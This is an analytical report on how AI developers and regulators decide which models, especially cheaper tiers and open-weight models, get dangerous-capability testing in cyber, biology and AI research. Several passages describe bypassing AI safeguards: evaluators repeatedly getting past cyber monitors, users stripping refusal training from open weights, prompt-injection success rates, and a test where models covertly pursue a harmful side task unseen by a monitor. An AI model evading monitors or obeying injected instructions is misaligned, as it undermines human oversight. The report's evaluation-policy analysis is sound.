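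Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

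The shorter lag was measured on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both open models did worse on The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even when it came out. DeepSeek was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

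A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also had fewer ranges than narrow tasks and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI adds that the estimate covers only cybersecurity and doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

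An open model four months behind could still lack the gains from that jump, the largest recent advance. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 almost never managed to develop an exploit by itself. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart is consistent with such a gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

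### When a danger comes to light after release

If Anthropic discovers that Opus 5 is more dangerous than it appeared in testing, it can tighten the filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and this is often easy.

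An error in the original assessment therefore has longer-lasting consequences for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If the developer takes three months to find and fix a problem in a closed model, attackers have about three months to exploit it. With open weights, they can keep using the model for as long as it remains useful.

People can also make an open-weight model more capable after its release. AISLE's scanner got better results from GPT-OSS-20b than a single question did, without changing the model, and others could train an open model further on security tasks. A pre-release test measures the model with the tools and methods available at the time, so evaluators need to leave a wider safety margin for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same score. They should also try fine-tuning the open-weight model and running it in a strong harness, since outsiders will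 be free to do both.

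## GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash: how OpenAI and Google classify their cheaper models

In July 2026, OpenAI classified all three GPT-5.6 models as High for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The three were Sol (the flagship at the time), the mid-priced Terra and the cheapest model, Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), smaller and faster members of a family had never received a High label before. OpenAI based the cheaper models' label partly on their own results and partly on precaution. To rule out the more serious Critical level, it relied mainly on tests of Sol.

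Google's Gemini line raises a different problem. Google released a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but shelved the Pro model of the same generation.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development. In the two areas where GPT-5.6 counts as High, the levels mean roughly the following:

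| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help with known severe threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |

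The biology levels roughly parallel Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

Each level covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as High in cybersecurity. On AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Sol and GPT-5.5 have the same label despite this gap, so Luna sharing that label doesn't mean it is as capable as Sol.

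### The biology label

OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model is High in biology. It sets most of the marks at about the level of a strong expert. In August it released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, with separate results for each in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The table combines the best July score in the family with Luna's August results:

| Test | Mark for High | Best score in July | Luna in August |
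|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | Above |
| Open-ended questions on published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) | 82.97% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | Above |

The updated Luna therefore passed three of the four tests, the same number as the updated Sol. Its label doesn't depend on Sol's scores.

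OpenAI nevertheless calls the label precautionary, and the evidence is weaker than passing three of four tests suggests. GPT-5.5 had scored higher on the last two tests in the table, and OpenAI suspects both are saturated. OpenAI also says that laboratory trials with people could change its conclusion.

The multiple-choice test also counts refusals as right answers, so that they aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without this adjustment and 83.8% with it, equivalent to about 39 right answers and 11 refusals on 60 questions. The adjusted score is an upper limit on the share of questions a model could answer correctly. That suits a test meant to rule out danger, but a score above the 80% mark doesn't establish that the model could answer that many questions correctly.

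Terra had the family's best score on this test in July, and Luna beat Sol on it in August. The test has 60 questions, each worth 1.7 percentage points, so these small leads may be due to chance. The results still show that the cheaper models are close to Sol on some biology tests, as Sonnet 5 was to Opus 4.8.

### Ruling out Critical in biology

For Critical, OpenAI used three design tests in July. It concluded that none of the three models reached the level, but the scores that OpenAI lists for the family are all Sol's:

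| Test | Sol | Mark for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well altered virus shells assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Identifying which of five similar proteins binds to a target | 7.6% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that binds better than a free tool's designs | 13.7% | 90% |

Sol is far below the last two marks, but a low score on the protein test may partly reflect how OpenAI set it up. The score counts a success in any of four attempts. Exactly one protein in each set works, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model this. A model that was told this and guessed at random would have a 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%, chance of at least one success. Sol's 7.6% probably reflects its tendency to choose a single protein as well as its knowledge of biochemistry.

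The virus-shell result came closest to its threshold, but OpenAI did not run that test in August. OpenAI classifies a model by the majority of three tests, and both updated models were already below Critical on the other two, so a third result could not have changed their classification.

That follows from the rule, but the rule is questionable. A majority vote fits poorly if a novel weapon requires all three skills, because failing one test would then be enough to rule it out. It also fits poorly if any one of the skills could remove the main obstacle, because passing one test would then be enough to cause concern. The rule also led OpenAI to skip the kind of test on which the order of tiers is least certain, since Sonnet 5 beat both Opus models on a similar test when it used reasoning alone.

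### The cyber label

OpenAI based Luna's High label in cybersecurity on its own results too, but these were mixed. The main July and August results were:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 hacking challenges (July) | 96.7%, above the High mark | Above the mark, between GPT-5.5 and Sol | Above the mark, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
| ExploitGym (July) | Best of the three | Similar to GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.4 |
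| CVE-Bench: attacking web applications (August) | Above the High mark | Not part of the update | Below the High mark |
| Simulated networks (August) | 10 of 12 scenarios | Not part of the update | 8 of 13 scenarios |

OpenAI selected the 63 challenges because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them, even with a lot of computing power. Luna's result on them supports the High label, although its CVE-Bench result counts against it. But OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 as High, and Luna did better than GPT-5.4 on the challenges, so a lower label for Luna would have been hard to justify.

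The network scores probably understate the gap between Sol and Luna. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 20% chance of success per trial would pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8^16), and one with a 90% chance would pass almost every time. These two models would score almost the same, although an attacker with only one attempt would find the second far more useful.

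The same scoring method makes Sol look weaker than GPT-5.5, which passed 12 of 13 scenarios. Sol failed one scenario that both GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, and one of its results is missing. Luna passed one scenario fewer than GPT-5.4. With so few scenarios, these gaps are too small to rank the models reliably.

### Ruling out Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI ruled out a Critical rating for Sol partly by running it for days against widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory errors and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something useful.

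OpenAI then extended the verdict to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on related tests, such as the hacking challenges. This is a bounding argument like Anthropic's, and it is fairly strong because ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, ranks the models in the same order. Writing exploits is close to the skill that held Sol back. Without the ExploitGym results, OpenAI would have depended more heavily on the hacking challenges, where Sol's score is already near the maximum.

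The verdict on Sol is the weaker point. A bounding argument needs an upper bound on the flagship's ability, but OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more. If OpenAI failed to bring out Sol's full ability, the result doesn't show how well Luna would do with better elicitation. The very large computing budget reduces this problem but can't remove it.

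In August, OpenAI classified the updated Sol and Luna as below Critical because their measured cyber abilities were similar to those of the July versions. It ran these tests on near-final versions and added no training intended to improve cyber skills before release. Relying on the earlier versions is reasonable for a minor update, but the updated Luna's rating now depends on two inferences, one from July's Sol to July's Luna and another from July's Luna to August's.

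### Self-improvement and outside tests

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in AI self-improvement. Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5 at finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments and at speeding up the training of a small language model. But both solved only some of the debugging tasks that had taken experienced researchers hours or days.

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests in August because, it said, the updated Sol was about as capable as the July version. It gave no separate reason for not testing Luna. Sol had outperformed Luna on enough other tests to make the conclusion about Luna plausible, but OpenAI was still inferring it from a larger model.

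The outside evaluations OpenAI reports also focus on Sol. SecureBio tested its biology skills, Irregular and AISI tested its cyber skills, and the research organisation METR assessed whether it could automate AI research. SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. OpenAI reports no comparable outside assessment of Terra or Luna, so only its own work supports their ratings.

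Outside testers can also reveal weaknesses in how a model was trained to refuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best performers refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, but they combine the model's own refusals with external filters, and OpenAI had switched off Sol's biology filters for the test. The comparison therefore makes the product look worse than it is, though it shows how much Sol's safety depends on the filters.

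### From earlier families to GPT-6.2

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's smaller models had stayed below High in every area. Zvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 came in Pro, Thinking and Instant levels, whereas GPT-5.6's Sol, Terra and Luna are different sizes, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI therefore had to decide which of the cheaper models to classify as High.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

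According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), by November both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. If so, the Sol tier reached Critical at most about two months after the Astra tier. Anthropic applied its stricter biology standard to Sonnet about four months after applying it to Opus.

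InfoCity's report needs some caution because it misstates one of OpenAI's performance claims. It says GPT-6.2 Sol outperforms GPT-6 Astra sevenfold on everyday tasks, while OpenAI claims only a higher score at about a seventh of the cost. The Critical rating could still be correct, and it is plausible for a model whose general score reportedly matches GPT-6 Astra's. Readers should be able to check it in OpenAI's own safety documents.

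InfoCity describes GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's first public model rated High in AI self-improvement and doesn't give Sol that label. Yet OpenAI reports that Sol scores within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. The labels may differ because Sol is weaker at AI research, or because Sol is just below the threshold and Astra is just above it.

OpenAI's specialised cyber models show that training can affect a model's risk rating as much as its tier does. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI said the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It offers the model only to vetted customers. A general-purpose model's rating does not automatically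 apply to a version with further security training.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash without a 3.5 Pro

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which do not correspond to OpenAI's Critical level despite the similar name. A conclusion about one of Google's more expensive Pro models can apply to a Flash model only if the Flash model does no better on the relevant tests.

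That is hard to assume for the 3.5 generation. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but released 3.5 Flash, so the obvious comparison is with the older 3.1 Pro. On Finance Agent v2, a test of financial research, the cheaper 3.5 Flash reportedly scored 57.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 43.0%.

These scores undermine any general assumption that a Flash model is weaker than the latest released Pro. They don't show how Google assessed 3.5 Flash for danger or, as the case of Sonnet 5 illustrates, that the model is more dangerous than 3.1 Pro. If Google relied on 3.1 Pro's results, it would need to show that 3.5 Flash did no better on the biology, cyber and AI-research tests themselves.

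Google could also use the shelved 3.5 Pro's test results as an upper bound on Flash's capabilities, even though Pro isn't on sale. That would work only if Google had tested Pro thoroughly and it outperformed Flash, which an unfinished model might not do. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the comparison without access to Pro. Testing Flash directly would avoid these problems.

### One label or separate tests

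When a flagship model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can give its cheaper models the same label or test each of them separately. Using the same label requires little testing but may restrict a harmless model. Separate tests can avoid that but may miss a dangerous model.

Suppose the cheaper model has probability q of being over the threshold. Unnecessary safeguards cost C, a dangerous model without safeguards causes expected harm H, and the tests cost T. The tests miss a dangerous model with probability m and wrongly flag a harmless one with probability f. Leaving aside costs that are the same either way, the expected costs are:

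same label: (1 − q) × C

separate tests: T + q × m × H + (1 − q) × f × C

If q = 50%, m = 10%, f = 20%, C = 1 and T = 0.1, the shared label has an expected loss of 0.5, and separate tests have an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.05 × H. Separate tests are better only if H is less than six times C. If the tests missed 0.1% of dangerous models instead of 10%, that limit would rise to 600 times C. When the potential harm is catastrophic, even a good test may therefore not justify removing safeguards from a cheaper model.

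Giving a cheaper model the same verdict as the flagship is riskier when the flagship is below the threshold, because the cheaper model then gets no extra safeguards. If it is stronger than the flagship at something important, nobody will notice without testing it. OpenAI could safely have extended Sol's High label to Luna even without testing Luna. It is riskier to extend the verdict that Sol is not Critical, yet OpenAI relied more on inference there.

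Testing each model separately would not necessarily cost much. Most of OpenAI's tests are automated, and it already ran many of them on all three models. The days-long search for exploits and the laboratory trials with volunteers cost more. OpenAI could reserve these for Sol and run every automated test for Critical on Terra and Luna.

OpenAI also used the separate results to give the models different safeguards under the shared label. All three have a two-stage monitor, which flags messages on sensitive topics and then uses a second model to determine whether to block them. Sol and Terra, but not Luna, also have a system that monitors their internal activity while they generate an answer and can pause the output. Leaving it out is reasonable if Luna is less capable, but it makes underestimating Luna's capabilities more dangerous.

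Because the models share a monitor, a method that gets past it may work on the cheaper ones as well. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. In every round of testing, often within hours, AISI found ways around the cyber safeguards that worked across many kinds of request. OpenAI worked to block the reported methods, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

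### Effects on users

The shared biology label seems to have caused few unnecessary refusals by the models themselves. On harmless requests about advanced biology, Sol and Luna avoided unnecessary refusals 98.9% of the time and Terra 97.8%, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude blocks by the external monitor, so users may have more harmless requests blocked than the refusal rates alone would indicate.

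Cybersecurity is more difficult because attackers and defenders ask for much of the same help. OpenAI says its safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but admits that they also hinder legitimate users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This compromise is sensible only while that model is clearly weaker at the task. As the tiers converge, retrying could give users the same help with fewer safeguards.

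OpenAI also loosens the restrictions for vetted security workers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how many of a set of sensitive but authorised cyber requests each model completed. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5%, Sol without the external safeguards 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol, 95%. Most of the restriction therefore came from Sol's own refusals, so removing the external safeguards would not have been enough to measure what the underlying model could do.

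Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told the magazine that the new access tiers were a good first step. He said the defensive tier fixed a gap that had left staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unable to use frontier models during a security incident. A false alarm may therefore deprive a defender of help during an attack.

Under the tightest restriction on GPT-5.6, the US government initially had to approve who could use Sol. OpenAI argued that this should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access, but Goller's example supports its point about defenders. The same concern applies to Luna, since a cheap model is often the only one a small security team can afford to run on all of its code.

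## The rules that decide which models are tested: Anthropic's policy, outside evaluators and the law

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis of a new model only when that model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. A cheaper model can match the flagship without meeting that condition. Outside evaluators also concentrate on flagships. Whether the main laws on advanced AI cover a model depends largely on the computing power used to train it, which distillation can keep low.

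### The trigger in Anthropic's policy

The rule has changed considerably since 2025:

| Version | When it applies | Compared with | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | The last model to get a comprehensive assessment | Assess the model comprehensively |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "Significantly more capable" | "Any of the models" in the latest Risk Report | Publish a discussion of the risks |
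| 3.4 (July 2026) | "Significantly more capable" | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis of the risks |

The earliest of these rules comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic used automated tests in "risk-relevant domains" to judge effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The official in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

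The current rule, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets no numerical threshold or time limit, so Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Sonnet 5 was clearly better than older Sonnet models, so it might have triggered the February rule on a loose reading of "any". It could not trigger the later rule, which changed "any" to "all", because Mythos 5 was stronger. The 2025 rule would probably have exempted Sonnet 5 too if Anthropic had recently given Mythos 5 a comprehensive assessment.

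The policy's current trigger governs what Anthropic publishes, not which tests it runs, and the policy doesn't stop Anthropic from running more. Anthropic explains why it might run fewer in Sonnet 5's system card, where it says it may leave out expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't push the capability frontier.

As a backstop, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every publicly available model and includes capability and alignment evaluations for each. However, it can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. A report can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months for the next report, longer than the three months between Sonnet 5 and its successor.

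The trigger covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, but not cybersecurity. Exceptional hacking skill alone would therefore not trigger the rule for a cheap model, although Anthropic does run cyber tests on its cheaper models.

### What Anthropic left out for Sonnet 5

Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 as follows:

| Area | Tests it ran | Work it left out |
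|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Five kinds of automated evaluation | Expert red-teaming and uplift trials |
| Chemical weapons | None dedicated to the area | Dedicated red-teaming |
| AI research | Five automated tasks | Staff survey and capability index |
| Cybersecurity | Four automated evaluations | No omissions announced |

Anthropic skipped the capability index because Sonnet 5 "does not advance the frontier". This reasoning is slightly circular, since the index is one way to find out whether a model advances the frontier. The omission probably made no difference, because Anthropic also had evidence from the automated tasks and Sonnet 5 was far behind Mythos 5. Skipping the index would be harder to defend if the two models were closer in capability.

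The biological assessment is less straightforward. For novel weapons, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion about that model. This argument requires a reference model that is at least as capable as Sonnet 5 and is confidently judged to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 did not clearly meet the first condition, because Sonnet 5 had done better on part of the virus-shell test. Mythos 5 was stronger overall, but Anthropic was much less sure that it was below the threshold than it was about Opus 4.8.

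Earlier staff surveys also provided limited evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 "or less capable" models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had saturated most of the relevant tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues might disagree:

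1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

A survey is still useful, since researchers notice weaknesses that automated tasks don't reveal. But extending its result to Sonnet 4.6 was a significant step, because Sonnet 4.6 approached or matched Opus 4.6 in several of Anthropic's evaluations. Asking the same employees about both models would have taken little more effort than asking about one.

### Sonnet 5.5 and the capability index

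Sonnet 5.5 was much closer to the flagship, with a published index score only 1.19 points below that of Opus 5.5 (167.93 to 169.12). That gap is smaller than the one between Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with wide error bars, and was "somewhat more capable".

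If each score had a standard error of one point and the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2, or about 1.4 points. There would then be roughly a one-in-five chance that Sonnet 5.5 is really the stronger model on this measure. The real uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

A combined score can also hide an advantage in one area. If the index were a simple average of ten tests, a model could trail by two points on nine of them, lead by 6.1 on the tenth, and still finish 1.19 points behind:

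(9 × −2 + 6.1) / 10 = −1.19

If the tenth test measured a dangerous skill, the lower average would not be reassuring. The index can help decide which models to examine more closely, but it can't replace tests in each risk area. Anthropic ran separate biological tests on Sonnet 5.5 and said the model was less capable than Opus 5.5 on "most" tests, rather than all.

With the two models this close, the bounding argument depends on how far Opus 5.5 is below the threshold, which is hard to say for AI research. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks AI has sped up its research significantly but not yet doubled its pace, and that the company's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements. If the flagship is close to the threshold, a small mistake about the difference between the tiers could mean the cheaper model is over it.

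Price can also affect whether a model crosses Anthropic's AI-research threshold. One way to cross it is to be able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A flagship that could do all this work at eight times the cost of the staff would not meet this part of the definition. An equally capable model at a quarter of the price, using the same number of tokens, would cost twice as much as the staff and would meet it. The flagship's result would therefore not apply to the cheaper model.

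There is no sign that this has happened. Anthropic said it cleared Mythos 5 because the model could not replace the researchers, not because it was too expensive. But as models become more capable, Anthropic will need to compare the cost of finished work as well as test scores.

Each model needs its own tests for misbehaviour, and Anthropic has run such tests on its cheaper models. In one test, the model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku's rate was low partly because it often declined to try, so the result reflects its behaviour as well as its ability.

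Haiku 5.5 was worse than Opus 5.5 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 7.1% of cases against Haiku and 1.0% against Opus. A cheaper model may be easier to trick into attempting a harmful plan, even if it is less able to carry one out.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model over the AI-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review.

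### Which models outsiders test

OpenAI's outside evaluators for GPT-5.6 focused on the flagship, but outside evaluators have also tested cheaper models. In 2025, METR measured the length of task that OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, and AISI later used Sonnet 4.5 as a comparison in its study of open-weight models. AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable 5. However, despite its tier's name, Sonnet 4.5 was arguably Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, so testing it was different from testing a model that the developer considered safely behind the flagship.

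Concentrating on flagships makes sense for a small organisation. A thorough evaluation needs expert time, large token budgets and often a version of the model without its safeguards. The developer controls access to the model and usually offers it in the few weeks before launch. An evaluator that can test only one model will normally learn more about new dangers from the strongest one.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone can test them after release without permission. For example, the US government's testing centre has worked with AISI to evaluate how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 is behind the frontier. A developer's cheaper closed model, however, may receive no outside test.

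Evaluators can also cover cheaper tiers by designing tests that developers run themselves. For example, Haiku's prompt-injection results come from a benchmark that AISI and the US centre created with the security company Gray Swan. Such tests make it easier to compare many models, but they give less assurance than independent runs because the developer controls the settings and decides what to publish.

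### Computing power in the law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider can argue that a model above this threshold should be exempt. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, reach and other characteristics.

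California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above this threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so whether a cheaper model gets an uplift trial still depends mostly on the developer's framework.

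Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for these rules. The company doesn't publish how much computing power it used to train its Claude models, so the existence of the framework doesn't show that every model is above either threshold.

A distilled model shows how much depends on what the law counts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two:

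training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. This takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, well above both thresholds. The teacher then generates 4 trillion tokens of practice material, and the developer keeps the best quarter. The developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including that quarter.

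| What counts towards the student | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The above and the teacher's writing | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| All of that and the teacher's own training | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A recital to the EU Act, which guides its interpretation, includes synthetic data generation in the computing that counts toward the threshold. That would put this student just above the threshold. If the teacher had generated only 2 trillion tokens, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^24, below the threshold, though the student might have had much the same abilities. A developer that collected the answers from a competitor's model might not be able to calculate the total, because it wouldn't know the teacher's size.

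California counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. The small model was trained from scratch on the teacher's answers, which does not obviously make it a changed version of the teacher, so it would probably fall outside the definition. If the developer had instead made it by deleting most of the teacher's parameters and retraining the rest, the case for counting the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations would be stronger. Developers of two models with the same size and ability could therefore have different legal duties.

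The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. At $2 per hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training the student would cost about $5 million, almost exactly at the threshold. Including the cost of generating text with the teacher would raise the total to around $16 million.

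That clause comes from the original bill. The governor signed the act on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the original wording may not match the duties now in force. The clause still illustrates the sensible principle that a regulator can learn more about a small model's abilities from its origin than from its training budget.

Thresholds based on computing power are useful because a developer can estimate how much a model will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure without running any tests. They work best as a first filter for finding companies that need supervision. They are much less suited to choosing which of a company's models to test, because distillation and better training methods change how much ability a given amount of computing produces.

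### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, has a more direct way to extend one model's assessment to another. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, and then release it without the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects for that risk.

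The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must know enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet further conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
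- On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could increase the risk.

These conditions are stricter than a general statement that the cheaper model is less capable. They apply to each risk separately, so a model could qualify in cybersecurity but not in biology. For example, Sonnet 5 was far behind Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but a biological assessment would have to explain its lead on the virus-shell test. An assessment of Haiku 5.5 would also have to explain its lead over Mythos 5.1 in predicting RNA properties, and its weakness at designing new sequences might explain it.

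Relying on lightweight benchmarks is a weakness because, on a saturated test, a cheaper model could meet the benchmark condition even if it were much more useful to an attacker. The other conditions help only if the developer has noticed the difference in some other way.

### Choosing which models to test

The main alternatives differ a lot in cost. Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year, four of them flagships. A full set of automated tests costs one unit per model, and expert red-teaming and human trials together cost ten, half of which goes to biology. These numbers are illustrative, but human work is usually the expensive part.

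| Rule | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| All tests on flagships, none on cheaper models | 4 × 11 | 44 |
| Automated tests on every model, human tests on flagships | 12 + 4 × 10 | 52 |
| The same, with human biology tests on three cheaper models that score close to the flagship in biology | 52 + 3 × 5 | 67 |
| The same as the second rule, with human tests on two cheaper models chosen at random | 52 + 2 × 10 | 72 |
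| The same as the second rule, with human tests on six cheaper models that pass an older flagship | 52 + 6 × 10 | 112 |
| All tests on every model | 12 × 11 | 132 |

Running every test on every release would remove the need for a bounding argument, but it would cost three times as much as testing flagships alone. It could also make each test worse. Anthropic's first policy required assessments every three months, but the company later extended the interval to six because teams were prioritizing frequent testing over thorough testing. In a review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. A developer that spread the same staff across three times as many models might repeat those mistakes.

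The best argument for concentrating tests on frontier models is that new dangers usually appear first in the strongest model, and evaluators can learn more from one careful study of it than from several hurried ones. The results can also guide safeguards for cheaper models.

The argument gives much less reason to skip automated tests. In the example, running them on all eight cheaper models raises the annual cost from 44 units to 52. Without them, nobody would learn that a cheaper model had an unexpected strength. Anthropic and OpenAI already run many of these tests on their cheaper models, so the disagreement in practice is mostly about human trials and expert work.

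Random spot-checks are unlikely to catch a single dangerous model. If one of the eight cheaper models had a problem that only human tests could reveal, checking two would find it at most 25% of the time. The main use of spot-checks is to find out whether automated tests predict the results of human trials. If evaluators predict from automated tests that Sonnet will help novices less than Opus, a human trial of both can test that prediction. A few such trials would help evaluators judge how far to rely on automated scores for other models.

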